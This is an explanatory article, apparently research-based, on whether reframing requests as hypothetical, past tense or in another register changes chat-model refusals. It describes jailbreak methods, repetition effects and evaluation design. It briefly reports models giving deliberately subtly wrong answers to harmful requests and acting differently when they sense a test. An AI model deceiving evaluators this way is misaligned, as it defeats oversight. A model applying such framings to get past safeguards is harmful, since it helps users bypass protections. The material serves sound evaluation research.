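# Can users steer a chat model by copying its style or asking hypothetically?

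## What is a framing, and how does a chat model come to refuse?

A chat model, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, is a computer program that replies to written messages in ordinary language. It answers most requests but declines some, usually because the content could help someone do harm or because the developer does not want the model to behave in a certain way. A reply that declines to give what the user asked for is called a refusal, and one that gives the substance of it is called compliance.

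A framing is the way a user presents a request, as distinct from what the user asks for. Many users believe that a refusal depends on framing as much as on content. They expect a model that refuses a plain request to answer it once they call it hypothetical, present it as some other task, or write it in the model's own style. Whether a new framing can change the answer depends partly on how developers teach a model to refuse.

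### From predicting text to refusing

A chat model starts out as a predictor of text. In pretraining, developers run a very large body of writing through the model and adjust its internal numbers so that it gives a high probability to each next token (a word or piece of a word), given the tokens before it. The resulting model can continue any text, but it has no settled habit of answering questions or of refusing to. It may follow a question with an answer, or with five more questions, as on a page of homework.

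Instruction tuning teaches a model to answer prompts. Developers collect prompts with good replies and train the model to imitate the replies. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, explains that the models learn from text formatted as conversations, in which they play only the assistant. The usual method, supervised fine-tuning, computes a penalty for each token of the model's reply, equal to the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that token. Training lowers the total penalty, to which a token with probability 0.9 adds about 0.1 and a token with probability 0.1 adds about 2.3.

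A model can learn to refuse in the same way. Developers add harmful prompts to the training set and pair each with a polite refusal. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) cites 2023 work by Bianchi and colleagues in which making refusals about 5% of the training pairs was often enough for safe replies to about 95% of toxic prompts. Because the model learns from examples rather than consulting a list of banned topics, its reply to a new wording depends on how it generalises from the wordings in the training set.

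Preference training comes next in many recipes. The model learns from judgements that one reply is better than another, rather than by imitating one target reply. This training makes the better kind of reply more probable. The judgements reward safety, but Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2025) point out in *Call Me A Jerk* that human raters also favour replies that seem helpful, polite and cooperative.

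Developers combine these steps in different ways. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) compares three ways of teaching refusal to small open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families: plain imitation, imitation of replies that include written reasoning before a decision, and a preference method. The study starts from models without chat training and matches the training settings so that different outcomes can be attributed to the method or the model family.

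Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe the procedure at OpenAI in some detail. In the supervised stage, a reasoning model receives a prompt together with the written safety policy and an instruction to consult it. The developers record the reasoning and the answer, remove the policy from the prompt, and train the new model on what remains. In the reinforcement stage, the model produces replies of its own and other models score them. For earlier models such as o3, the score depended on whether the model had correctly refused. For GPT-5, OpenAI replaced this with two scores between 0 and 1, safety (s) and helpfulness (h), and multiplied them:

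r = h × s

A clearly unsafe reply has s = 0 and so gets no reward, however detailed or helpful it is. A bare refusal may have s = 1 but gets little reward because h is low. For a risky request, the highest reward therefore tends to go to a reply that stays general or offers a safe alternative.

OpenAI made the change because the older training was sensitive to wording. Yuan and colleagues gave o3 two versions of a technical request, both asking for the same information. The model answered the version that could have come from an exercise and refused the one that sounded more like a plan. The researchers picked this single pair to illustrate a weakness, so it doesn't show how often this happens, but it does show that wording alone can determine whether a widely used model refuses.

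More training would not remove every such case. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) acknowledges that no training process covers every situation that arises in real use, and that a model can give the right outputs in training for unintended reasons.

Some services also run separate filters, which block a request or a reply without any decision by the chat model. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, sent 200 harmful prompts to each of 16 models and found that filters stopped 2% of the requests. A change in wording may affect the model's reply but not a filter, or the reverse.

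### Roles and the labels that mark them

A model receives a conversation as one long run of text. To keep the participants apart, the application attaches a role to each message, a label that tells the model who wrote it. In the first version of its specification, OpenAI (2024) refers to special tokens, markers that stand apart from the ordinary words of the message. The main roles are:

- system, for instructions from the company that runs the model;
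- user, for what the person in the conversation types;
- assistant, for the model's own messages;
- tool, for the output of a program such as a web search.

OpenAI adds a developer role for the businesses that build products on its models. In OpenAI's October 2025 scheme, system messages outrank developer messages, which outrank user messages. Assistant messages, tool messages and text that a user quotes have no authority of their own. OpenAI released another version on August 18, 2026, but the changes named in its *Model Release Notes* (2026) concern other matters, such as teenagers and false premises.

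The application sets the label on each message, so text that a user writes in the model's style is still labeled as a user message. Developers with direct access to a model can also insert assistant messages that the model never produced. The model may not always go by the label, however. Researchers use the term "role confusion" for cases where a model treats text as coming from the source it sounds like instead of the source on the label.

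### One request in several framings

A request to be insulted makes a convenient example, because it is harmless and yet some models have refused it. Meincke and colleagues used "Call me a jerk" in 2025 to test GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model of the time. The same request might take these forms:

| Framing | Example | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | "Call me a jerk." | Nothing; this is the point of comparison |
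| Hypothetical framing | "Suppose we were in a film and you had to call me a jerk. What would you say?" | The insult belongs to an imagined scene |
| Indirect task framing | "Coach me in staying calm. Start by calling me a jerk." | The insult becomes a step in an exercise |
| Casual register | "go on, call me a jerk lol" | The tone |
| Formal register | "I should be grateful if you would address me as a jerk." | The tone |
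| Assistant-like register | "The user would appreciate a brief, light-hearted message addressing them as a jerk." | The text resembles the model's own prose |

In each row, a reply that satisfies the user contains the same insult aimed at the same person. Hypothetical framing presents a request as imagined, supposed or fictional. Indirect task framing asks for the same content as part of another task, such as coaching, editing or classifying. Register is the level and manner of language in a text, and it can change without any explanation of why the user is asking. A message may combine several of these.

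It is easy to change the request by accident. "Call me a bozo" asks for a different and perhaps milder word. "Call me a jerk, I am totally fine with it" adds consent, a fact about the situation that can fairly change the answer. If the user supplies an insult and asks for better grammar, the model contributes almost nothing new. OpenAI tells its models to carry out such limited requests even with sensitive text, because the user already has the content. An editing task is a framing of the original request only if the model would have to come up with the insult itself.

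Framing can also change the kind of reply a model gives. *DeflectBench* (2026) tests four models on requests for fallacious arguments under seven framings. When the request was framed as coaching, refusals almost disappeared, but between 89% and 99% of the compliant replies, depending on the model, included a label marking the argument as fallacious. A labeled argument suits a student well enough, but not someone who wanted to pass it off as sound.

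To isolate the effect of framing, researchers use a paired design, sending the same request in two framings and comparing the replies item by item. For instance, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) built 2,587 pairs for *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* in which only the presentation changes, from real to hypothetical.

### Two meanings of steering

Steering a model can mean changing the tone, opinion or content of an answer it would have given anyway, or getting it to comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. Developers want most changes of the first kind to be easy, so success at them is poor evidence that a user can overcome a refusal.

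OpenAI distinguishes hard rules from defaults, which users may change. Users can change some defaults, such as tone and style, implicitly. For example, a user who asks for a realistic pirate lifts the default against swearing without mentioning it. To change the defaults of truthfulness and objectivity, the user has to ask explicitly. Hard rules concern serious dangers, and nothing a user writes is supposed to override them. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to answer a request it was trained to refuse.

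The insult falls under a default. OpenAI tells its models to avoid gratuitous abuse unless someone explicitly asks for it. It gives the example of a short, balding professor who wants to be roasted, and counts a refusal as a violation. Refusing to call a willing user a jerk is therefore a false refusal, meaning the refusal of a harmless request. A framing that gets the model to comply brings it closer to what its developer intended. The same framing might have no effect on a refusal that comes from a hard rule.

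### The scale from refusal to compliance

A chat model can refuse a request, comply fully, or do something in between. Meincke and colleagues print sample replies to a request for an insult. One is a refusal, in which the model says "I prefer to engage in more constructive conversations." Another is a hedged answer, in which the model offers the insult on a condition: "If calling you a jerk helps you process things, I can do that". A third is a full answer: "Alright, you're a jerk!" In partial compliance, the model gives some of what the user asked for and withholds the rest, such as by writing three rude jokes when asked for ten. This hardly arises with a one-word insult.

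Li and colleagues sort replies into full compliance, partial compliance and non-compliance by the content they deliver, because a reply sometimes starts with a refusal and then provides the material, or starts by agreeing and then withholds it. Two people independently labelled 100 replies and agreed on every one. An LLM judge, a language model that labels replies in place of a person, matched the final human labels on 95 of the 100. Over the whole experiment, the models complied fully 17% of the time and partially 4% of the time. The compliance rate is therefore 17% or 21%, depending on whether partial compliance counts, and that choice could make a small framing effect appear or disappear.

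Yuan and colleagues measure the helpfulness of safe replies separately, on a four-point scale where a hard refusal scores 1 and a complete answer scores 4. A reply that gives none of what the user requested can still score 3 if it offers good alternatives.

Refusals can also fall without compliance rising. Nayan and colleagues label replies as hard refusal, soft refusal, ambiguous or compliance. With their real-world wording, one small DeepSeek model gave hard refusals to 16.5% of the prompts, complied with 11.2%, and gave ambiguous replies to about 72%. A user may therefore avoid a refusal and still not get an answer.

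### When an effect counts as reliable

Chat models choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can be refused once and answered the next time. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) repeated identical prompts with five random seeds, which fix the sequence of random choices, and at several temperatures, which set how much randomness is allowed. The decision to refuse or answer flipped at a mean rate of 7.8% at temperature 0 and 19.4% at temperature 1. The models were small, with 7 to 12 billion parameters, so the rates may differ for large commercial models. But testing a framing poses the same problem on either kind, because some refusals would have gone away if the original prompt had just been repeated.

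Suppose a model answers a plain request 20% of the time. If attempts are independent, the chance of at least one answer in k attempts is 1 − 0.8^k, or 49% for three attempts. A user who gets two refusals, rewords the request and then gets an answer will probably credit the new wording, though a third plain attempt would also have had a 20% chance of success. The framing has an effect only if it raises the answer rate above 20%.

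An effect is reliable, in the sense used from here on, if it beats simply asking again and also holds across requests, paraphrases and models. Each condition guards against a known source of variation:

- Requests differ in how firmly models refuse them. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, non-compliance stood at 95% for violent crimes and 47% for specialised advice.
- Paraphrases differ even when nobody intends them to. Meincke and colleagues wrote seven control versions of the insult request, meant as neutral points of comparison, and GPT-4o mini complied with them at rates from 2% to 90%. Some of the versions included consent and some did not, which may explain part of the spread. A framing can look powerful or useless depending on which of them it is set against.
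- Models differ because their training does. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) finds large differences in refusal between released chat models, and their developers have not published the training data that might explain them. One of these models, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, complied with about 70% of the requests in a set of harmful prompts, which leaves a clever framing little to add.

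## What do users report, and why can a transcript not settle it?

The belief that framing decides the answer dates back to the first days of ChatGPT, which OpenAI released at the end of November 2022. Within days, users were posting transcripts in which it refused a request, then complied after some rewording. In *A new AI game*, a blog post of December 4, the software developer Willison (2022) made this a game. The player opens a new chat, asks for ideas for crimes, gets a refusal, and then tries to get the model to answer anyway. Willison suggested mentioning the villains of a novel or discussing an imaginary world of opposites. Other people were already calling the practice "jailbreaking".

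Users' early lists of tricks included hypothetical situations, such as plays, games and thought experiments, and requests for an answer in an unusual form, such as a sonnet. They also included small changes of manner, such as more polite wording. Some people in the same discussions had doubts. One wrote that pressing the "try again" button was often enough, and another found that prompts copied word for word had stopped working within days.

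In *Tone control, part 2*, a blog post of April 30, the novelist Sloan (2026) described Claude as eager to match the register of its user, and even that of the documents it was reading. Sloan called this "voice capture" and considered it a subtle kind of sycophancy, the tendency of a model to please its user at the expense of candour. Google's Gemini seemed colder and less malleable to Sloan. This is one person's impression of tone, and it describes the model copying the user, whereas the popular belief is that users can steer the model by copying it. Even if Sloan is right, a model that adopts a user's casual manner may still refuse the same requests as before.

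### Collections of prompts that worked

Researchers began to gather the prompts that users were sharing. Liu, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering*, took 78 from a website devoted to them and found some form of pretending in 76 (97.44%). This figure measures how popular pretending was. Liu and colleagues point out that pretending is easy because the user only has to change the setting of the conversation, whereas other tricks take more skill.

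The same study included a control, which few transcripts do. The researchers asked GPT-4 plain questions, 25 times in each category of forbidden use. In two of the eight categories, political campaigning and high-risk government decisions, the model answered every time, so no prompt could have raised the rate. The evidence that framing helps was stronger for illegal activities, where GPT-4 answered none of the 25 plain attempts but about 70% of the attempts that used the collected prompts. Framing could clearly affect whether the GPT-4 of early 2023 answered, at least with prompts that users had already selected for success.

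*WILDTEAMING at Scale* (2024) sorted about 105,000 uses of jailbreak tactics from real chat logs, roughly six per prompt, into some 5,700 clusters. When a message combines six tactics, its success doesn't show which of them mattered, or whether any did. Both collections also started from prompts that had already worked, so they can't show how many similar prompts failed.

### What users do after a refusal

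Complete chat logs also contain the failures. Deshmukh, Benedict and colleagues (2026) used them in *The Garden of Forking Prompts* to study how people revise their requests for stories. The logs come from WildChat, a public collection of 4.8 million conversations. People agreed to have their conversations published in return for free access to OpenAI models, which ranged from GPT-3.5-turbo to GPT-4o and o1-mini. These models date from 2024 or earlier, so the results may not hold for current ones.

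The researchers linked similar prompts into trees, with the earliest version as the root and later edits as branches. In 94.2% of cases, the user had revised a prompt from a different conversation, so a study of single conversations would have missed most of the retries. According to a refusal classifier, the models refused about 23% of sexually explicit story prompts and 1.9% of the others.

Many users asked again after a refusal. Of the sensitive prompts that followed a refusal, 17% repeated the earlier text unchanged within two hours, compared with 8% of those that followed other replies. Presumably, people also resend prompts to get another version of a story. For the average user, resending a prompt after a refusal avoided a second refusal about 36% of the time.

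If a user of these models was refused, added "hypothetically" and then got a story, resending the original prompt unchanged might have had about a one-in-three chance of avoiding another refusal. The chance for a typical refused prompt could be lower, because users chose which prompts to resend and may have favoured borderline ones. A reply that isn't a refusal may also fall short of a full answer.

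Among users who tried both, resending the prompt worked 28% of the time in a new conversation and 7% of the time in the same one. This fits Willison's remark that the model was much harder to trick once the conversation had begun with the plain request. A user who opens a new chat to try a different wording changes both the wording and the conversation, so the new chat alone may explain a success.

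In 83.1% of trees that contained a jailbreak prompt, the earliest one was at the root, meaning it came first. Deshmukh and colleagues suggest that jailbreaking is typically a strategy from the outset and not a reaction to refusal. The method may overstate this somewhat, because a plain request that shares little wording with the later jailbreak would end up in a different tree. Some of these users may have asked plainly beforehand. Users who did open with a jailbreak never learned whether a plain request would have worked.

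People also rewrite prompts when the model hasn't refused, often because they want a different story. Among trees with no refusals, those on explicit themes were still about 1.5 times as large as the same users' other trees.

### Failed attempts, controls and chance

A typical transcript shows a refusal, a new wording and an answer. The person who posted it may have left out other wordings they tried first, and they rarely will have repeated the original request as many times as they reworded it. Without those attempts, a reader can't tell whether the new wording made an answer more likely or the model just happened to answer that time.

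Suppose a model answers a certain request 5% of the time, whatever the framing. Over 20 independent attempts, the chance of at least one answer is

1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 64%.

If a useless framing has a 5% chance of getting an answer, a user who tries 20 of them will, more often than not, find at least one that seems to work. A well-known study of rewording requests in the past tense also made 20 attempts per request. If 1,000 people each try a useless framing once, about 50 will get an answer, and only those people will have a success to post.

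In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of repetition alone by sending 50 harmful requests, without any framing, to Llama 2, a small open model from 2023. The model answered none of them when they tried each request once. When they sent each request 100 times at an ordinary temperature, an LLM judge found at least one successful reply for half of the requests. An informal check by hand put the figure at about 42%.

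The number of attempts can change which of two methods looks better. On another small model, Nguyen and colleagues turned a 32-point lead for one jailbreak method into a 50-point deficit by changing how many attempts each method had and how the attempts were arranged. They recommend that researchers give the unmodified request the same number of tries as the modified one. Likewise, a user who tries a new framing ten times would need to try the old wording ten more times for a fair comparison.

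The 64% holds for a single request with a fixed 5% chance of an answer on each try. If 5% is an average over many requests, the figure can be lower, because repetition may help a great deal with some requests and not at all with others. For example, if the model answers half the requests 10% of the time and never answers the other half, 20 tries will get an answer to ½ × (1 − 0.9^20), or about 44%, of the requests.

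Real refusals are uneven in this way. *The Instability of Safety* tested 876 harmful prompts 20 times on each of four models and labelled each response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Most prompts received the same label every time, but between 18% and 28%, depending on the model, received more than one. Full compliance occurred at least once in 454 of the 3,504 combinations of prompt and model, and in those cases the median number of tries needed to get it was two.

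Stability also varied with the subject of the request. Replies to a request counted as unstable if fewer than 16 of the 20 runs agreed. One of the models, Llama 3.1 8B, gave unstable replies to 89% of the copyright requests but to none of the 15 requests about self-harm. A user who tries a framing on song lyrics may therefore see it succeed often and wrongly expect the same on other subjects.

Single replies are poor evidence for the same reason. At temperature 1, one reply from Llama 3.1 8B matched the majority of five about 90% of the time. If the errors are independent, at least one reply will be atypical in about 18% of comparisons between one plain reply and one framed reply. Using three replies for each would raise the match rate to about 95%.

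Averages over many prompts are steadier than single replies. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) compares replies that use the most probable token at every step with replies whose tokens are sampled at random. On three sets of prompts and two small Qwen models, sampling lowered the refusal rate by between one and four percentage points. If a framing moved the average by 30 points, the change would be well outside that range, but a two-point change would be hard to distinguish from the effect of sampling.

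Some newer models are also more consistent, at least on mild requests. *DeflectBench* uses fairly harmless requests for fallacious arguments and includes five runs of each combination of claim and prompt. GPT-5.5 refused either all five times or not at all in about 92.5% of the combinations. When a framing changes five refusals into five answers, chance is a weak explanation. However, five refusals don't prove that the model would never answer, since a model with a 5% chance of answering would still refuse five times in a row 77% of the time.

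### What a fair test needs

*Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) presents a design that deals with most of these problems. It tests whether a model behaves differently when a request appears to be part of a safety evaluation. Ordinary users have little reason to try that framing, but the design would work just as well for testing "hypothetically".

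The researchers wrote two paraphrases of each request and put both into three frames: a safety evaluation, a message from a live user, and a standalone request that served as the neutral comparison. Only one clause changed between frames, and the role label stayed the same. They collected seven replies to each version, one at temperature 0 and six at higher temperatures. That makes 2 × 3 × 7 = 42 replies per request, or 840 per model for the 20 requests in their pilot study.

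To get the effect of a framing on one request, they subtract the rate in one frame from the rate in another, separately for each paraphrase, and average the two differences. The following invented results for the request to be insulted show how this works:

| Wording | Plain request | Hypothetical framing | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Call me a jerk." | 2 of 7 answered | 5 of 7 answered | 3/7 |
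| "Please say that I'm a jerk." | 4 of 7 answered | 5 of 7 answered | 1/7 |

The average difference is 2/7, or about 29 percentage points, in favour of the hypothetical framing. The second wording beats the first by 2/7 as a plain request and ties with it as a hypothetical, so the average difference between wordings is 1/7, or about 14 points. Burnat and Davidson propose comparing the two effects to avoid mistaking ordinary sensitivity to wording for an effect of framing. A test of only the second wording would have found a framing difference of 1/7, half the average.

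The paraphrases have to ask for the same thing. Burnat and Davidson list four questions for checking this:

- Do both versions ask for the same information or product?
- Are they equally difficult to answer?
- Would a typical model make the same decision to comply or refuse?
- Would an answer reveal the same content?

The pair "Call me a jerk" and "Explain why people call each other jerks" fails the first question. Three people are meant to rate each pair without seeing the frame. In the pilot, a language model rated the pairs instead and accepted all 20, which is weaker evidence that they match than human ratings would be.

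A full study would also include harmless requests as controls. Burnat and Davidson reserve a quarter of their planned 480 requests for them. Controls help distinguish a framing that makes a model more willing to answer everything, including requests for recipes, from one that acts more specifically on refusal by changing only the replies to risky requests. They can also show whether a framing makes the answers worse, for instance by turning clear instructions into vague dialogue.

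The pilot shows why 20 requests are too few. One model, OLMo-3-Instruct, refused 59% of the time in the evaluation frame and 47.5% in the neutral one. If the frame had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur by chance in about 7 of 1,000 such experiments. But 29 of that model's 48 harmful replies came from a single request. The researchers estimate that they would need 103 requests for an 80% chance of detecting the 12-point effect, and 884 for the 4-point difference between the evaluation and live-user frames.

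Models from three other families showed the opposite tendency and refused more often when the request seemed to come from a live user. An effect found in one chatbot may therefore be reversed in another. The persuasion experiments by Meincke and colleagues at the Wharton School, like the past-tense study, are controlled research and have to meet these requirements.

### Errors of judges

Few researchers can read thousands of replies, so most rely on an automatic judge. The simplest kind searches for stock refusal phrases and counts every other reply as a success. Nguyen and colleagues repeated 50 plain requests 100 times each, and by this method every request succeeded at least once. Some of the apparent successes were incoherent text that contained words from the request.

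The framing can cause replies to be scored wrongly. When Nguyen and colleagues used requests translated into less common languages, the phrase search gave a success rate of 96%, while an LLM judge gave 2.7%. Of 50 final replies from one model, 31 had only translated the request back into English. For a science-fiction framing, the LLM judge gave a success rate of 37% and a specially trained classifier gave zero. Stories are evidently hard to score, a particular problem for research on fictional framings.

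*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six judges with human labels on two sets of replies. The best judge, JADES, splits a request into smaller questions and scores how well the reply answers each. It agreed with the human labels on 92.3% of the first set and 95.2% of the second. Its false positive rate, the share of failed replies it counted as successes, was 5.8% on the first set and 3.9% on the second. JADES's designers built the first set, but JADES also performed best on the second.

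Another judge, JailbreakBench, was right about 85.5% of the second set, but only 64.7% of the replies it counted as successes were successes according to people. Mu's figures imply that it counted about 85 of the 330 replies as successes, about 30 of them wrongly, and missed about 18 of the 73 real successes. It would have reported a success rate of 26%, where people found 22%. The two kinds of error partly cancel in the total, but they would still make an item-by-item comparison of framings unreliable.

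Repeated attempts make a false success more likely. If a judge mistakes 5.8% of failed replies for successes and its errors are independent, a request that fails all 20 times has about a 70% chance (1 − 0.942^20) of being marked a success at least once. Plain refusals are easier to recognise than the mixed replies in Mu's data, so the chance should be lower for them. Still, a study that counts the best of 20 replies needs a more accurate judge than one that averages all 20.

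LLM judges can also be inconsistent. In *The Instability of Safety*, one of the Qwen models gave five identical replies to each of 154 prompts, but an LLM judge labelled those replies differently for 9 of the prompts. Using two judges can help catch these errors, but both judges can agree and still be wrong. The two judges in *DeflectBench* agreed on 98.9% of refusal labels, and the paper still treats the finer categories as provisional until people have checked them.

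Two judges sometimes measure different things. Burnat and Davidson first used a judge that assessed whether the model had helped with the harmful task, and they hid the framing from it so that it could not influence the label. They then labelled the same replies with a second judge, which checked for unsafe content. For most of the models, the two judges agreed barely more often than chance, and much of the difference between model families disappeared. A story may contain unsafe material without helping anyone do harm, so a hypothetical framing could raise one judge's score and leave the other's unchanged. Researchers can guard against this by having people label a sample of replies from each framing and reporting the judge's errors separately for each.

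## Does calling a request hypothetical change the answer?

Hypothetical framing can make a model refuse less often, but it doesn't reliably make the model more helpful. In a comparison of 35 open models, the framing barely changed compliance on average, although a few models complied much more often. Researchers also use "hypothetical" to mean different things. The request may name an imaginary website or organisation, the prompt may describe the situation as hypothetical, or the decision may belong to someone other than the user. A result for one of these may not hold for the others.

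### Real and made-up names

Nayan and colleagues sent 2,587 pairs of requests to one small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. Each pair makes the same harmful request twice. The "real" version mentions a plausible website or organisation, and the "hypothetical" version replaces it with an obviously invented one. *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* (Abdelnabi and Salem, 2025) describes a dataset with a matching number and design of pairs, so the two datasets are probably the same.

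In a harmless example, both versions might be requests for a grumpy restaurant review, one to post at an ordinary web address and the other at an address containing the word "mock". Abdelnabi and Salem didn't label either version hypothetical because they wanted to see whether a model would notice the setting without being told.

Nayan and colleagues report these results:

| Type of reply | Real name | Made-up name | Change in points |
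|---|---|---|---|
| Hard refusal | 16.5% | 10.7% | −5.8 |
| Soft refusal | 0.2% | 0.3% | +0.1 |
| Compliance | 11.2% | 11.4% | +0.1 |
| Ambiguous | 72.1% | 77.6% | +5.5 |

Using made-up names cut hard refusals by about a third, or roughly 150, but added only about three compliant replies. Nearly all of the difference was an increase in ambiguous replies.

Replies to individual requests changed from refusal to compliance about twice as often as the reverse. Because the compliance rate stayed almost level, the made-up names probably also turned some compliant replies into ambiguous ones.

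An ambiguous reply neither declines the request nor clearly fulfils it. Abdelnabi and Salem had trouble with such replies in their experiments, where models wrote at length, complied in part, or changed the request into something milder.

The labels are also uncertain. Nayan and colleagues acknowledge that they measured most changes in behaviour with simple rules, so they may have missed help in some of the ambiguous replies. About three-quarters of all replies were ambiguous, so helpfulness could have risen or fallen without changing the compliance rate.

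A reply that looks like full compliance may still be useless. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* describes models that respond to harmful requests with text that sounds harmful but is subtly wrong. A judge that checks only whether the model appears to answer would conclude that the hypothetical framing had worked.

Abdelnabi and Salem found a larger effect when they asked models to act. They wrote 150 pairs of tasks, such as forging a student's transcript, and told the model to use a document-writing tool. One version of the transcript task named a real university and the other an invented one, such as "Test University". They counted any reply that filled in the tool's form as compliance. QwQ-32B complied with 36.2% of the real versions and 69.7% of the invented ones. The rates were 20.1% and 37.5% for Qwen3-32B, and 12.0% and 20.8% for Distill-Qwen.

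The rates nearly doubled, but the request also changed. A transcript from a university that doesn't exist is of little use for deceiving an employer. The two versions ask for different products, so the pair fails one of Burnat and Davidson's checks for matched requests. Some of the extra compliance may be a reasonable response to a less harmful task. A test of the framing alone would keep the real university's name in both versions and change only whether the user called the task hypothetical.

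### Five wordings on 35 models

Nayan and colleagues did vary the framing in a broader experiment. They took 200 harmful requests from HarmBench, a widely used safety test, and tested each in its original wording and in four framings. One framing stated that the situation was real, and another that a grader would assess the response. The researchers called the other two "academic standard" and "structured deception". An LLM judge labelled 19,775 replies, an average of 113 for each combination of model and wording.

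The largest rise in compliance came from the words "hypothetical situation", but the paper doesn't specify which framing contained them, and its appendix on prompt wordings covers a different experiment. By elimination, the phrase must belong to the academic or the deception framing. The average result is the same either way, because the models complied with 18.1% of requests under both framings, compared with 18.0% under the original wording.

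Calling the situation real lowered average compliance from 18.0% to 12.2%, and mentioning a grader lowered it to 13.2%. In one model, compliance fell by 44.3 points.

Only 21 of the 140 comparisons (four for each model) were statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests, and these included both rises and falls. When keywords replaced the LLM judge, just one comparison was significant, and the drops for "real" and "graded" almost disappeared.

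Compliance rose the most in Qwen2-7B, by 30.1 points. Since the average over all 35 models rose by only 0.1 points, compliance in the other 34 must have fallen by about 0.8 points on average.

Nayan and colleagues describe the models with large rises as mid-size base models, which have no chat training. One reason these models seldom comply with a plain request may be that they don't treat the text as a request, and adding a sentence about a hypothetical situation might make the task clearer. Most chatbot users never use a base model, so the 30-point rise is weak evidence about the refusals they encounter.

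The researchers also checked how much the results varied when the wording stayed the same. The measured rates for 120 harmless prompts in identical form differed by 0.14 points on average and 0.83 at most, so random variation can't explain a five-point drop. The check doesn't cover paraphrases, so another way of saying "this is real" might have a larger or smaller effect.

Calling a request "real" lowers compliance, while calling it "hypothetical" leaves the average unchanged. One possible explanation is that models already treat many of these plain requests as artificial, so calling them hypothetical adds little. Abdelnabi and Salem found some support for this when they gave three models 100 requests from HarmBench. Depending on the model, the models described the task in their reasoning as a constructed or simulated scenario in 14% to 28% of cases, without being prompted to.

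Models that were better at telling test conversations from ordinary ones also tended to be less affected by the HarmBench framings. The rank correlation was −0.79 (−1 would be a perfect inverse relationship), and −0.77 after adjusting for model size. This correlation across models doesn't show that recognising tests protects a model from framing.

Some larger commercial models also refuse much more often when told that a situation is real, while others don't. *VirtualCrime* (2026) puts models through a simulated crime scenario and then questions them about logs of the actions. In some versions, the questioner claims that a user is carrying out the plans in the real world. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused in 4.5% of runs without such a claim and in 73.2% with the strongest version, which added a statement about responsibility. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused in 91.8% of runs even without the claim. Six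 other models never refused.

One of the six models, DeepSeek-R1, rated the claim credible in over 90% of runs with the stronger versions and still answered the questions. A model can evidently rate a user's claim about the situation credible without changing its decision. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro almost never rated the claim credible, so their behaviour may have stayed the same for a different reason.

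### The past tense and the future tense

In an older study, *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) found much larger effects from a change of tense. They had GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrite 100 harmful requests as questions about the past. A harmless equivalent would be to replace "How do I make soap?" with "How did people make soap?" They tried up to 20 fresh rewrites of each request and counted it as answered if any attempt succeeded.

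GPT-4o, then a leading model, answered 1% of the direct requests. It answered 57% of the past-tense versions on one attempt and 88% within 20 attempts. The one-attempt comparison is fairer, but repetition alone can't explain the 88%, since trying each direct request 20 times at a 1% success rate would get at most about 18% of them answered.

The researchers repeated the experiment in the future tense. According to their GPT-4 judge, the rates for five of the models were:

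| Model | Direct request | Future tense, 20 attempts | Past tense, 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1% | 61% | 88% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | 5% | 53% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0% | 25% | 74% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0% | 11% | 27% |
| o1-preview | 2% | 56% | 78% |

The future tense worked less well than the past tense on every model. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that models treat questions about history as more benign than "hypothetical future questions". This is their interpretation of the future-tense result, and they didn't test words such as "hypothetically" or "suppose". A model might treat "Suppose you wanted to make soap" differently from "How will people make soap?" The exact future-tense wording is also uncertain, because the appendix repeats the past-tense instruction where the future-tense one should be, presumably by mistake.

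The choice of judge changed the results considerably. A judge based on Llama 3, which counted a reply only if it gave specific details, put GPT-4o's past-tense rate at 65% instead of 88%. Some of the gap may come from the request itself, since a general account can answer a question about what people once did but not a request for instructions. With o1-preview and the smaller o1-mini, the researchers noticed that many of the apparent successes were of limited use. For instance, a model might explain how people write a certain kind of article without writing one.

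Andriushchenko and Flammarion then tried to remove the weakness by training GPT-3.5 Turbo on past-tense requests paired with refusals. They used rewrites of 50 requests for training and kept the other 50 for testing. When the refusal examples made up 2% of the training data, the past-tense success rate fell from 74% to 24%, and at 5% it fell to zero.

The extra training also made the model refuse more harmless requests. On a set of borderline but acceptable requests, false refusals rose from 3% to 6% with the smaller share of refusal examples and to 22% with the larger one. When refusals made up 30% of the data, the model refused 61% of the harmless requests. Developers can close this gap fairly easily, but they need enough ordinary conversations in the training data to keep the model from refusing too often.

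The newest models in the study were o1-mini and o1-preview, both from 2024, so the rates are now mainly of historical interest. The survey *SoK* (2026) reports that recent reasoning models, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are much harder to jailbreak overall than models released before 2025. That doesn't show how often a particular framing still works, and models newer than those in the survey may differ.

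### Someone else's decision and the user's own

Hypothetical framing can also change the opinions a model gives when refusal isn't at issue. In *Advising or Convincing?*, Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026) tested this with 220 questions that have no agreed answer, on subjects from public policy to etiquette. They used six recent models: GPT-5.6 Terra, Grok 4.6, Claude Sonnet 5, Ministral 14B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen3.8-27B.

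The researchers first made each model choose a side, several times, to establish its own position. They then asked about the same question in new conversations, in three ways:

- For advocacy, the user asks for the strongest argument for a given side.
- In the hypothetical version, the user has "been asked" the question, leans towards one side, and wants help thinking it through.
- In the advice version, the user faces the decision personally, and again leans towards one side.

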